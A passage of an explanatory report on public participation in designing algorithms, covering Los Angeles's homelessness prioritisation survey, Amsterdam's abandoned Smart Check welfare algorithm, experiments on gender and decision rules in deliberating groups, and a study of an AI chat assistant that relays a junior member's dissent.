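The board was improving a score, which was only one of the things that decided who got housing. *CES Permanent Supportive Housing Prioritization and Matching Guidance* (2023) set out a separate policy for matching people with flats, five months before the project published its report. The researchers stress that ranking people by need is different from allocating homes.

From 2016 to 2018, 51% of the people who received supportive housing were Black. If LAHSA had picked everyone who scored 17 or more on the new scale, the figure would have been 45%, and lower still with the old scores. Caseworkers' judgement, eligibility rules and other factors had apparently made up for some of the survey's bias. Johnston and colleagues report that the committee on Black homelessness had similarly found that Black clients got supportive housing at least as often as others. But they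 returned to homelessness much more often, a problem that a fairer score does little to solve.

It also leaves open what a fair allocation would be. A system could give each racial group an equal chance of getting housing or an equal chance of getting out of homelessness, but the project's researchers proved that it generally cannot do both. This was probably the most important fairness question in the project, and the community board had no power to settle it. The researchers had built an algorithm that could pursue either goal, but officials decided to hold off on using it.

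The board also had no power to end the ranking, only to improve it, because LAHSA needed some method of ranking people to keep its federal money. Stevens doubts that *any* tool can be right when there are so few homes, and she finds it hard to reconcile a human right to housing with a demand that people score 15 first.

### Is the new survey in use?

The new survey appears to be in use, but it took a long time. The Los Angeles City Council had told LAHSA to produce a reform plan by April 2023. Ten months later, LAHSA still hadn't delivered one, and caseworkers were using the old survey. In December 2024, a LAHSA director told Stern that the new survey would be in use by January 2025.

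A flyer for caseworkers, Los Angeles County's *Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool (LA HAT) Training* (2026), advertises training sessions in April 2026 for a 19-question survey that "replaces the former VI-SPDAT". The flyer does not mention the USC project, but the survey has the same number of questions and the same aim of predicting "adverse events". The board's work on the wording has therefore most likely reached the people it was for, which does not happen in many participatory projects.

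It is less certain whether anyone will check the results. In June 2026 HUD announced that it was suspending all funding to LAHSA and the wider Los Angeles programme. LAHSA gave up its federal roles in September, according to Schrank's *LA regional homeless authority bows out of federal roles* (2026). The county will take over the homelessness data, according to MyNewsLA's *LA Region Homeless Entity Awards LA County as Data Lead* (2026). The researchers asked for regular checks by race, which need those data, and no such check of the new survey seems to have appeared yet.

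### One person at a time

Facilitators can also protect people from higher-ranking stakeholders by talking to each person alone. Kuo, Shen and colleagues, in *Understanding Frontline Workers’ and Unhoused Individuals’ Perspectives on AI* (2023), did this in a US county where an algorithm had been ranking people for housing for more than two years. The algorithm uses a person's county records, not a questionnaire, to predict whether they will be booked into jail, stay in a psychiatric hospital or visit an emergency room more than four times in the next year.

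Kuo and colleagues met 21 people, of whom five were homeless, seven had been homeless, and nine worked for the county or for charities. Each session lasted nearly two hours and paid $60. The participants needed no technical knowledge, and not much reading either, because the researchers had turned the design of the algorithm into eight short comic strips about a homeless person called Jamie. The strips covered choices such as what the algorithm predicts and which data it uses. Each one worked in the same way:

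1. The first panels explained a choice that the developers had faced.
2. An empty panel asked what the participant would do.
3. The researcher showed a few anonymous answers from other participants, including people from the other groups.
4. The last panel revealed what the developers had actually done.

A homeless person could thus disagree with a county official without facing one. Participants could also talk about Jamie, the comic character, when they did not want to talk about themselves.

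The laypeople's criticism of the algorithm was precise, although county staff had doubted that they could say anything useful about it. One man who had been homeless described going to hospital in severe pain. Staff there searched him three times, apparently because his record suggested drugs, and he left. Someone who avoids hospitals after being treated this way leaves fewer records, so the algorithm may rate him as safer. A charity worker suspected that jail and hospital stays measured "financial cost to systems that have power" more than harm to people.

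Much of this applies to Los Angeles, where the list of harms is very similar. The new survey at least asks people about their lives instead of relying on their files. But the researchers set its points by checking old answers against county records, and the only hospital visits they counted were to the county's own hospitals. Someone who was too frightened to go to hospital, or went to a private one, could count as unharmed. The researchers also found that a model with access to people's county records would rank them correctly 83% of the time. Part of the gap between 83% and 60% may arise only because people who use county services a lot tend to keep using them.

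Kuo's participants also questioned the ranking itself, as Stevens did, and several wanted help to come sooner. They could speak freely, but they never met, so they could not form a common position or bargain for it. The researchers had some agenda power of their own because they chose which anonymous answers to pass on. The Los Angeles board had less freedom to question the basic plan, but after two years of meetings it produced a survey an agency could use.

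The two methods would work well together. If each board member had gone through the comic strips alone before the June 2021 meeting, the story about the hospital searches might have come up while the data scientists were still deciding what counted as harm. Kuo and colleagues recommend using the strips that early because developers who have put money and work into a system tend to accept only small changes.

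## Amsterdam's welfare check: a council that said no

The community board in Los Angeles could improve a ranking but had no power to end it. In Amsterdam, a board of welfare recipients and their advocates told the city to abandon an algorithm, but the city kept working on it for another 20 months.

The algorithm, called Smart Check, picked out welfare applications that seemed to need a closer look. Reporters from MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw obtained the model and its test results, and describe what happened in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city's own account, on its research website Openresearch.amsterdam, differs from theirs on how well the system worked.

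### What the city wanted

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker reads the application and can pass it to investigators, who may ask for bank records, summon the applicant, or make an unannounced home visit. This can delay the money. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Overlooked mistakes also do harm, because people must repay benefits they should not have received. The city cared more about preventing such debts than about catching as many fraudsters as possible, according to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025).

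The city began designing Smart Check in 2019. It hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of its investigations. It projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. It scored each application on 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses, and flagged any application that scored above 0.56. According to the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, one employee then checks whether a flagged case is worth investigating, a second investigates, and a third decides.

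The city also had to choose a definition of fairness. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* works out four candidates for the first version of the model:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among applicants with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
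| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows show the model treating non-Dutch applicants worse, and the last shows the reverse. The city chose the second row, known as the false positive share:

$$\text{false positive share} = \frac{\text{people wrongly flagged}}{\text{everyone in the group}}$$

The city reasoned that needless investigations hurt people, so each group should bear an equal share of the harm. This is sensible, but the formula divides the number of people wrongly flagged by everyone in the group, including people whose applications do need investigating. The figures in the table imply that 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate. If the model wrongly flagged 14% of each group, it would meet the city's definition, but an applicant with nothing to investigate would have a 26% chance of being flagged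 if Dutch and a 35% chance if non-Dutch.

Equalising the third row would avoid this. It amounts to equal opportunity if being left alone counts as the benefit. Neither the city nor the journalists describe welfare recipients helping to choose between these definitions.

### The advice to stop

The Participation Council had up to 15 members, among them benefit recipients, advocates and representatives of interest groups. They received an allowance and could advise the city on work and income whether or not it asked. In late 2021, about two years into the project, city employees presented Smart Check to the council, explained its purpose, data and bias analysis, and answered questions. The members remained unconvinced after two more meetings. "Everyone was against it," said Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member who helped found the group Women on Welfare in the 1970s.

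In March 2022 the members advised the city to stop. They made three objections:

- Variables such as year of birth would build bias into the model, because treating age as a sign of fraud is discriminatory.
- Only around 3% of applications are fraudulent, so processing everyone's personal data in this way is disproportionate.
- The city was using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control.

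The city dealt with the first objection by removing age and other variables that could introduce bias. In response to the second, it took more care to show that it used personal data responsibly, but the members had objected to using the data for this purpose at all. The third objection proved well founded. The elected city council learned of the pilot only in March 2023, a year after the letter and the same month the city had planned to start. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt that the city council was "being informed" rather than asked to vote.

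The Participation Council was therefore on the placation rung of Arnstein's ladder, where people can advise but the powerholders decide. It could influence which facts went into the model but not whether to have one. Its members then used their only other power, which was to stop taking part.

The council's members left before May 2022, when the city's analysts ran the model and found heavy bias, so they had no say in what the city did about it. Someone from Women on Welfare might well have asked how the model treated mothers, which the city never examined. But if the members had stayed, the city could have presented their attendance as support. Even without them, Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, found the city's many consultations encouraging. Guidelines for responsible AI recommend consulting the people affected, as the city did, but they seldom specify what should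 happen if those people object.

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, which had a €35,000 contract, all approved the project. Nothing suggests that Deloitte approved it because of the fee, and the city also paid the Participation Council's members. But these reviewers had little to lose if the model made mistakes, whereas some council members could have had an investigator come to their home. Privacy officers and consultants also tend to assess whether an organisation is doing something properly rather than whether it should do it.

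### "Too much emotion"

De Koning doubted that the Participation Council would ever have supported Smart Check. He said there was "too much emotion in that group" about the benefit system and that its members were very scared of another scandal. But he joined the team only after it had corrected the first model, when the members had already left, so he was probably judging discussions he had not attended.

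The members had reason to be scared. In 2021, the year of the presentation, the Dutch government resigned because the state had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, after using an algorithm to create risk profiles. Most of the parents were migrants or the children of migrants.

The letter also contained an argument that anyone could check without sharing the fear. Caseworkers flagged about 7% of cases, and more than half of investigations found nothing, so less than 3.5% of cases had something wrong. That fits the members' figure of 3%. If officials gave this argument less weight because upset people made it, they came close to testimonial injustice, or at least to the bias towards calm speech that Young described. The interviews do not show whether they did, and officials may have understood the argument and still rejected it.

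De Koning was probably right that better explanations would not have won approval. But people who object to the whole idea have no useful way to take part in a consultation where only "yes" and "yes, with changes" can make a difference.

### The bias moves around

The team tested the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model did not use nationality or gender, yet it was biased on both, which shows that deleting sensitive variables achieves little. The team also examined its caseworkers' decisions, which organisations rarely do before introducing an algorithm, and found a different bias.

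| | Wrongly flagged more often, by nationality | Wrongly flagged more often, by gender |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, 2022 | Non-Dutch, by 30%; non-Western almost twice as often as Western | Men, by 14% |
| After reweighting | Almost no difference between Western and non-Western | Men |
| Pilot, 2023 | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

Reweighting makes some past cases count more than others while the model learns. Among cases that had needed investigating, the team gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. It did the opposite among cases that had not needed investigating. The model therefore learned a weaker link between needing investigation and the facts that distinguished non-Western applicants.

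This nearly closed the gap the city had targeted, but other gaps widened. The share of flags that were wrong differed more between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants than before. The first model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and this gap also grew. The city told the journalists that its bias analysis had not included whether applicants had children.

In internal tests, the reweighted model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. De Koning concluded that the project could continue because the model was fair. In the register, the city told residents that Smart Check treated groups more equally than the existing method on almost every sensitive characteristic.

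### An adviser to the city

Hans de Zwart, a former director of the digital rights organisation Bits of Freedom, had been advising the city informally on its AI systems for nearly two years when he saw the plan for Smart Check in February 2023. He was a researcher at the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences, in a group that develops digital technology with the city, according to the university's *Responsible IT*. There is no sign that he also advised the Participation Council.

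He wrote to officials before the pilot, arguing that reweighting could make the model fair to migrants as a whole and still leave it unfair to, say, migrant women. Suppose there are 100 applicants in each of four groups, and the model wrongly flags these numbers:

| | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Migrant | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 20 | 20 | 40 |

The model wrongly flags migrant women three times as often as Dutch women, even though separate tests by gender and by background find no bias. The city could test each of the four combinations of gender and background, but that could still miss a bias against migrant women in certain postal codes. De Zwart warned that such biases would be hard to detect. Dividing the pilot's 1,600 applications by five yes-or-no characteristics, for example, would produce 32 groups of about 50 each, too few for a reliable comparison.

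His deeper objection was that a city should not use data on past behaviour to judge what its residents will do. The Participation Council had said something similar a year earlier, but he could also explain in technical terms why the city's remedy might fail. That explanation could have helped the council's members in early 2022, when the city responded to their complaint about bias by deleting variables. De Zwart was already advising the city then, so a facilitator would only have had to introduce them.

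Officials heard him only after the model was ready and the bias tests looked good, and the city went ahead with the model.

### Two accounts of the pilot

The pilot ran from April to August 2023, by the city's account, and covered nearly 1,600 real applications.

| | The city's project page | The journalists |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Appeared better than the old method | No better than caseworkers |
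| Needless flags | Fewer false positives | More people flagged, and too many of them wrongly |
| Bias | Inconclusive | Against women, Dutch nationals and parents |

The first two rows are hard to reconcile. If a model flags more people and is right about the same share of them, the number of wrong flags must go up. The two sides may have used different comparisons. Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' first screening during the pilot, so there were no human decisions from the same months to set against it. (In the Pulitzer Center account, a person reviewed each application too.)

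The journalists' account of performance seems more reliable. They published their method and data, and they report that their results largely agree with the city's internal reports. But they depended on the city to run their tests, because privacy law prevented it from sharing individual records, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier figures. Their explanation for the extra flags is also plausible. They say the threshold of 0.56 was too low because more than half of the past cases in the training data had needed investigating, far more than among ordinary applicants. The city could easily have fixed this by raising the threshold.

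The city's description of the bias results as "inconclusive" is easier to defend. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, or 22% more women. A gap at least that large would occur by chance about 15% of the time even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women. The actual numbers may differ, but a pilot of this size can easily be too small to show whether the model is biased.

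### Who stopped it?

The team did not think the results justified scrapping Smart Check. De Koning wanted about 12 more months to refine it, although he admitted that the city could not "definitely" say it was not discriminating.

In early November 2023, de Zwart presented a recommendation to the city administration and council. He argued that using the algorithm carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown it to be useful enough to justify that risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman (a member of the city's executive) in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. He later told the council that other parties would "rightly" have criticised him for a pilot that showed enormous bias.

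The order of events suggests that the pilot data mattered most. The city carried on after the Participation Council objected to bias in March 2022 and after de Zwart did so in early 2023, and it stopped only once its own pilot had produced disappointing results.

But the people who knew the data best wanted to continue, so the data alone did not decide the matter. Someone had to judge that uncertainty about discrimination was a reason to stop rather than to collect more data. De Zwart had recommended stopping for that reason a few weeks earlier, and this time the city council heard his advice too. The public record does not show whether his advice was decisive or only supported a decision the alderman was going to make anyway.

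The Participation Council's influence is even harder to find. The city notes on its project page that the city council's concerns "reflected those of the Participatieraad", the Participation Council's Dutch name, and this is true of bias. But if the pilot had found equal treatment and better detection, the alderman's reason for stopping would have disappeared, while the Participation Council's objection that the check was disproportionate would have remained. The city would then very likely have kept Smart Check against the members' advice. They got the outcome they wanted, but they had no power to stop the check themselves.

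Curto and Comim want stakeholders to feel empowered to reject a system, and van der Vliet and the other members clearly did, but no rule gave their refusal any effect. A veto would be hard to justify, since 15 unelected people can't fairly decide for all the city's taxpayers and roughly 35,000 welfare recipients. A weaker rule might have been enough, one requiring the elected city council to vote before work continues on a project the Participation Council has advised against. Amsterdam's city council did not take a position until April 2024, when it agreed with the alderman. A vote in 2022 would have come before most of the testing, when the city had less invested in a project that cost an estimated €500,000, plus Deloitte's fee.

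### What stayed in place

Stopping Smart Check left the caseworkers' screening in place, which the city had found in its own analysis to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. For this reason, Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called the decision "a bit like no decision". He pointed out that de Zwart's worries about layered biases apply to caseworkers too. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human officials, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically.

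The city's best argument is that it can test a model before using it, publish it and adjust it, all of which is harder to do with the habits of dozens of people. If Smart Check had worked as intended, fewer welfare applicants would have faced needless investigations.

When the journalists asked van der Vliet about bias in the existing system, she replied that the members had always said it was discriminatory. The members wanted the city to work on other problems, such as benefits that lag behind the cost of living, the duty to document every change in one's life, and distrust of welfare recipients. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply. These ideas were outside the question the city had put to the Participation Council. Some were also outside the city's control, because national law obliges municipalities to punish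 mistakes, as a city spokesperson pointed out.

Even within the chosen project, the range of options was narrow. In *Hoe ‘algoprudentie’ kan bijdragen aan een verantwoorde inzet van machine learning-algoritmes*, Meuwese, Parie and Voogt (2024) judged that Amsterdam had developed its model more carefully than Rotterdam, which had used more than 60 characteristics to score people already on welfare. But they could not find out why Amsterdam had chosen machine learning or why it had not considered simpler rules that are easier to explain.

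Amsterdam promised a report on bias among its caseworkers, then postponed it several times. No one outside the city administration has been able to make the city deliver it. The power to stop an algorithm would not have helped the council's members get the report, so they would also have needed some power to make the city act.

### The council disappears

On 12 December 2023, a few weeks after the alderman's decision, the city's executive proposed abolishing the Participation Council. The city council agreed on 24 January 2024. The official decision (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024) cites an evaluation that found the system was not working properly. The decision does not mention Smart Check, and there is no evidence that the city was punishing the members for their advice.

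The timing was still unfortunate. A city council committee discussed the final evaluation of Smart Check on 14 February, less than two weeks after the abolition took effect, so the body that had opposed the project for two years could no longer comment on it. The members had advised the city not to use Smart Check, but the city has since credited them, in an overview of citizen panels on Openresearch.amsterdam, with "valuable input on the design and use" of the algorithm.

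While it prepared a new system, the city planned to consult organisations that represent people on welfare. The Participation Council had included both such representatives and benefit recipients. The interim plan would therefore rely more on how well representatives know what recipients think.

### Can other people speak for claimants?

Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, tested this with 3,249 people in the United States and Britain. In the first two of their three experiments, participants read about an AI program that would decide welfare applications some weeks faster than a public servant but wrongly reject more people. For each combination of speed and error, they chose between the two on a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). A random half answered for themselves.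 In the other half, claimants answered as they thought non-claimants would, and non-claimants answered as they thought claimants would.

| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 987, of whom 20% claimed benefits | 1,462, of whom 48% claimed Universal Credit |
| Combinations rated | 36 | 20 |
| Reward for accuracy | None | 3p for each guess within 5 points of the group's average |
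| Claimants' own willingness to use AI, compared with non-claimants' | 5.9 points lower | 5.7 points lower |
| Non-claimants' guesses about claimants | 6.4 points too high (95% interval 4.4 to 8.4) | 4.2 points too high (2.6 to 5.7) |
| Claimants' guesses about non-claimants | 4.8 points too low (0.5 to 9.2) | 0.9 points too low, which could be chance |

In Britain, non-claimants were 5.7 points more willing than claimants to use AI, and when they were paid to guess how willing claimants were, their guesses were still 4.2 points too high. Trying to see the claimants' side had moved them only about a quarter of the way from their own view to the claimants'. In the American experiment it had not moved them at all, and non-claimants more or less attributed their own opinion to claimants.

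British claimants did much better when they guessed about non-claimants, but American claimants did not. Only 95 American claimants were in that condition, so their average is uncertain. The evidence that claimants understand non-claimants is therefore weaker than the evidence that non-claimants misunderstand claimants.

Dong and colleagues found no credible evidence that the British non-claimants guessed more accurately if they had claimed other benefits in the past, knew a current claimant, or expected to claim soon. This matters for advocates and pantry staff, who often speak for people they know well. However, the experiment did not test professional advocates, who work with claimants every day rather than just knowing one.

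In the third experiment, 800 Americans, half of them claimants, chose between pairs of AI programs. Claimants gave speed about half as much weight as non-claimants did. When non-claimants chose on claimants' behalf, they overestimated how much claimants cared about both speed and accuracy. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants may care about other things that non-claimants fail to recognise. These might include privacy and democratic control, which were the subjects of two of the three objections in the Participation Council's letter.

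The differences are small, about 6 points on a 100-point scale, and the experiments were about AI that decides applications, whereas Smart Check only flagged them. But a well-meaning spokesperson who has never claimed benefits is likely to overestimate how comfortable claimants are with the system. Because the organisers also hope to hear that claimants are comfortable, nobody in the meeting would have a reason to question the spokesperson. A simple poll of residents would not correct the error either, because non-claimants usually outnumber claimants.

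A facilitator could use a short, inexpensive survey to check how well the representatives know claimants' views. Before the first meeting, each representative writes down how they expect claimants to answer five or six questions about the system, and the organisers then put the same questions to a few hundred claimants. If the guesses are badly off, everyone knows before negotiations begin.

The same check would be useful for representatives who are claimants themselves. When the British participants considered an AI exactly as fast and accurate as a public servant, their answers had a standard deviation of nearly 29 points, about five times the average gap between claimants and non-claimants. Two claimants picked at random may easily differ by more than that gap. Amsterdam seems never to have surveyed its welfare recipients about Smart Check, so many of them may have minded it less than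 the Participation Council did.

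## Experiments on who speaks and who is heard in unequal groups

A claimant who attends in person does not have to rely on others to guess her views. But she still has to get a turn to speak, be taken seriously, and influence the group's decision. A facilitator can give her a turn, but the others may not listen, and even if they do, they may still make the decision they had already planned.

Each real project followed one set of people, so we can't know how those people would have behaved under other rules. Experimenters can set up many groups and change one rule at a time. Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012), in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, did this with 470 people in 94 groups of five, at two sites in the United States. Each group had to choose the most just way to divide money, from letting everyone keep what they earned to sharing everything equally, with various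 guaranteed minimum incomes in between. Members would later earn money by correcting spelling errors, and their group's choice would determine how much each of them kept. They did not yet know what the work would be, so they could not tell who would be good at it.

Discussions lasted 25 minutes on average and ended in a secret ballot. An assistant read out the instructions and then sat apart, so nobody chaired the discussion. The researchers randomly varied the number of women in each group and whether the group had to decide by majority or unanimously. They recorded every member on a separate audio track and measured each person's share of the talking, which would be 20% if everyone spoke equally.

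| Women in the group | Majority rule: each woman / each man | Unanimity: each woman / each man |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% / 21.8% | 17.9% / 20.5% |
| 2 | 16.6% / 22.2% | 17.6% / 21.6% |
| 3 | 16.3% / 25.5% | 17.3% / 24.0% |
| 4 | 20.4% / 18.3% | 17.8% / 28.9% |

In a 25-minute discussion under majority rule, a lone woman would speak for a little over three minutes and each man for about five and a half. Under unanimity, she would speak for four and a half minutes. Adding women helped only under majority rule, and three women out of five were still not enough for equal speaking time. Each figure comes from six to ten groups, so the general pattern is more reliable than any single number in the table.

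Unanimity would help a lone woman in a group of five because the other four need her vote. They have a reason to find out what she objects to, and she has a reason to tell them. Under majority rule, four people who agree can decide without hearing the fifth. Karpowitz and colleagues think the unanimity rule also creates an expectation that everyone will take part, which affects the discussion long before the vote.

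But unanimity protects anyone who is outnumbered, including people who don't need protection. A lone man among four women took 18% of the speaking time under majority rule and 29% under unanimity. The researchers therefore advise organisers to require unanimity when women are outnumbered and to use majority rule when women are a large majority. They also found that women talked longest in all-female groups, which partly supports holding separate meetings like those of the Los Angeles board.

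### Being taken seriously

After the discussion, each participant privately named the most influential member of the group. The last column below is a rough estimate of how often a woman would have come first if gender had made no difference, given how many women were in the groups.

| A woman got the most votes | Majority rule | Unanimity | If gender made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with one or two women | 13% | 25% | about 28% |
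| Groups with three or four women | 73% | 53% | about 70% |

So the conditions that gave women more time to speak also brought their influence close to what would be expected from their share of the group. No lone woman in a majority-rule group came first, although with only nine such groups this could happen by chance about one time in eight.

Speaking time accounted for 59% of the effect that the rule and the number of women had on the gap in influence. The researchers assigned the rules and the groups, but not how long anyone spoke, so this result does not show that a facilitator can increase people's influence by giving them more time to speak. People with something useful to say may both talk more and impress others more.

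Interruptions are a more direct sign of how a group treats a speaker. In *Gender Inequality in Deliberation* (2014), Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant classed each interruption in the same recordings as positive, such as agreeing or completing the speaker's thought, or negative, such as objecting or changing the subject. When women were few and the group decided by majority rule, about 70% of men's interruptions of women were negative. With four women in the group, the figure was below 20%. Requiring a unanimous decision also lowered the negative share when women were few. The number of women and the decision rule hardly affected how men were treated.

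In one majority-rule group with two women, a man told one of them to go ahead because he talked too much. He then interrupted her three times in about 20 seconds, another man took over and spoke for nearly a minute, and she never finished her point.

Outnumbered women under majority rule also received less support, with positive interruptions at 40% of the rate for men in their groups. A facilitator who only counts speaking turns would miss this difference. The classifications are somewhat uncertain, since two coders agreed 79% of the time on whether an interruption was negative in the cases they both checked.

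### Changing the decision

The groups also set a guaranteed minimum income in dollars, so the researchers could check whether women's standing in the group affected the amount. American women tend to be more concerned than men about children and poverty, and more willing to spend money on them. In *Does Descriptive Representation Facilitate Women's Distinctive Voice?* (2013), Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Goedert report that under majority rule, mostly female groups set the minimum $3,580 higher than mostly male groups. They found no clear difference under unanimity rule.

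Some of the $3,580 may come from votes rather than persuasion, because a group with more women has more people who want a generous minimum. The researchers accounted for the number of liberals in each group, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

The decision rule also affected which subjects came up. Where women were outnumbered, a woman was the first to mention children, family, the poor or the needy in 6% of groups under majority rule and 31% under unanimity. Only 13% of outnumbered women mentioned children under majority rule, compared with 46% under unanimity. Nobody had forbidden the subject, so a group can narrow its agenda without anyone using formal power to do so.

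Raising these subjects did not necessarily bring outnumbered women closer to the decision they wanted. Under majority rule, the more they talked about these subjects instead of taxes and salaries, the less generous their group's minimum income was. Mendelberg and her co-authors describe this as a backfire, but it could also be that women pressed the point hardest in groups that were already heading for a low minimum.

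### A veto for the credit manager

The lender's workshop has six applicants, a credit manager and an analyst. The lender's staff have higher status but are outnumbered, like the lone man among four women. Requiring unanimity would probably encourage the staff to speak more, although they need that encouragement least.

The experiment also left out an advantage the lender has. Participants were not told what would happen if they failed to agree. In the workshop, without an agreement, the lender's current policy stays in place, so a veto is worth far more to the credit manager than to an applicant.

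Majority rule would suit the joint meeting better, as long as the lender has promised to act on the result. Unanimity could help when the applicants meet on their own. The seasonal worker with the late winter payments might be the only one of the six with that problem, and under that rule the other five would need her agreement before taking a position to the lender. No experiment has tested this combination. A veto can also go unused, as P12's may have in EARN Fairness.

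### Does a moderator make the difference?

Facilitators usually have people take turns, invite quiet people to speak, and ask everyone to agree at the start not to interrupt. They rely on these techniques more than on voting rules. Software can enforce some of them, for instance by making people queue for the microphone. Researchers have rarely tested the techniques one at a time, so it is hard to say which ones work.

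The largest body of evidence comes from Deliberative Polls, which combine several of them. Organisers invite a sample of the public, give everyone balanced briefing material, and divide them into small groups with trained moderators. Participants also question experts and fill in a private questionnaire before and after the discussions.

In *Deliberative Distortions?* (2022), Luskin, Sood and colleagues examined 2,601 combinations of a group and an issue from 21 of these polls. They tested whether the group's average opinion moved towards the opinions its socially advantaged members had started with, and found no routine or strong movement of this kind. In *Deliberation & the Challenge of Inequality* (2017), Siu also concludes from evidence on such discussions that deliberation need not be unequal.

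This is encouraging evidence against the view that high-status people always get their way. But it does not isolate the moderators' effect, because participants also had briefing material and access to experts. The measure is also limited. Suppose a group's average support for demographic parity is 5 out of 10, and its better-educated members start at 3. A fall in the group average to 4 counts as movement towards the advantaged, whether they bullied the others or had the better argument. If the average stays at 5, the measure records no movement, even if they talked for most of the evening.

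The groups also had different tasks. Deliberative Polls normally ask for private opinions at the end, so a participant can listen politely to a confident speaker and then ignore him on the questionnaire. She can't do that in a workshop that has to agree on one fairness metric.

Moderators can steer a group. In 2004, São Tomé and Príncipe, a small African island state, held meetings across the country about how to use its expected oil money, and assigned the discussion leaders at random. *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations* (Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu, 2006) compares the conclusions reached under different leaders. Who led a meeting greatly affected its answers, explaining more than a third of the variation on many questions. However, a national experiment on gas revenues in Tanzania, run by Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues, found no sign that facilitators or fellow participants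 had swayed people's views.

The two results may be compatible. The São Tomé study looked at the answers that whole meetings gave, whereas the Tanzanian one looked at individuals' opinions, and a leader has more opportunity to shape a joint answer than a private one. The Tanzanian discussions also used national experts and a more structured format. James Fishkin, who invented the Deliberative Poll, co-authored both the Tanzanian study and the review of 21 polls, and Siu helps run his research centre. Fully independent tests would be more convincing, though these connections are no reason to dismiss the results.

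Even very good chairing leaves some inequality in place. Lupia and Norton, in *Inequality is Always in the Room* (2017), argue that people infer status from bodies and imagined backgrounds as well as from words, and find it difficult or impossible to "unsee" it. Even if a moderator gives the applicant and the credit manager three minutes each, the other participants will still know which of them is the credit manager.

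The words used in a debate can also favour one side. In *Democratic Equality Beyond Deliberation*, Justin Pottle argues that the concepts people bring to a debate often reflect the perspectives of advantaged groups, which makes it harder for others to express what is wrong. If everyone at the workshop calls a late payment a "default", the seasonal worker has to challenge that word before she can discuss the loan.

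### An AI that takes the junior's side

If people discount a speaker because of her status, one remedy is to let somebody else make her point. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), a Korean team unconnected with the food-rescue study, tried this with an AI in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*. They put 96 people into 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The groups discussed company decisions in an online chat, choosing a new team leader and a contractor.

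The researchers assigned the roles at random and made them matter in two ways. The seniors' instructions favoured the safe option and the junior's favoured the bold one, so the junior usually disagreed with everyone else. The junior also believed that the seniors would decide whether she got a bonus, although everyone received the same pay in the end. The chat labelled every message "Senior", "Junior" or "AI".

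Each group held one 20-minute discussion without AI and another with one of two versions:

- **Counterarguments.** After every eight messages, the AI questioned the emerging majority view, usually with a gentle question.
- **Relay.** The AI did the same, but the junior could also send it private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors did not know that this channel existed.

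The second version was supposed to be safer for the junior because it mixed their points with the AI's own, so the seniors wouldn't know that any person had disagreed. With an ordinary anonymous suggestion box, the seniors would know that somebody disagreed, and in a group with one junior they would quickly guess who.

| Juniors' average | No AI | Counterarguments | Relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |
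| Psychological safety (1–7) | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised (1–7) | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process (1–7) | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

With counterarguments, juniors felt less marginalised and more satisfied, and their psychological safety (how free they felt to disagree) was about the same as before. With the relay, they felt less free to disagree, more marginalised and less satisfied than with no AI. The seniors' ratings barely changed.

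The evidence that participation rose was weaker than the evidence that safety fell. Juniors with the relay typed more text but did not send more messages, and the increase in text was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Some of the extra text may also have been private messages to the AI, which the seniors never read in the juniors' own words.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, report that the groups' decisions matched the seniors' preference in 80% of cases across all conditions. Neither version of the AI seems to have changed who won. The seniors' three-to-one majority also contributes to the 80%, since three people who agree will usually prevail over one even among equals.

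### Why the relay backfired

The explanation in both papers is that the seniors did not take the AI seriously. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one senior said. Nobody was hurt when they ignored one of the AI's own counterarguments, but when they ignored a relayed message, the junior knew that the opinion was hers and could not defend it without revealing that. One junior had expected her view to get more recognition coming from the AI, and felt "a little intimidated" when it did not.

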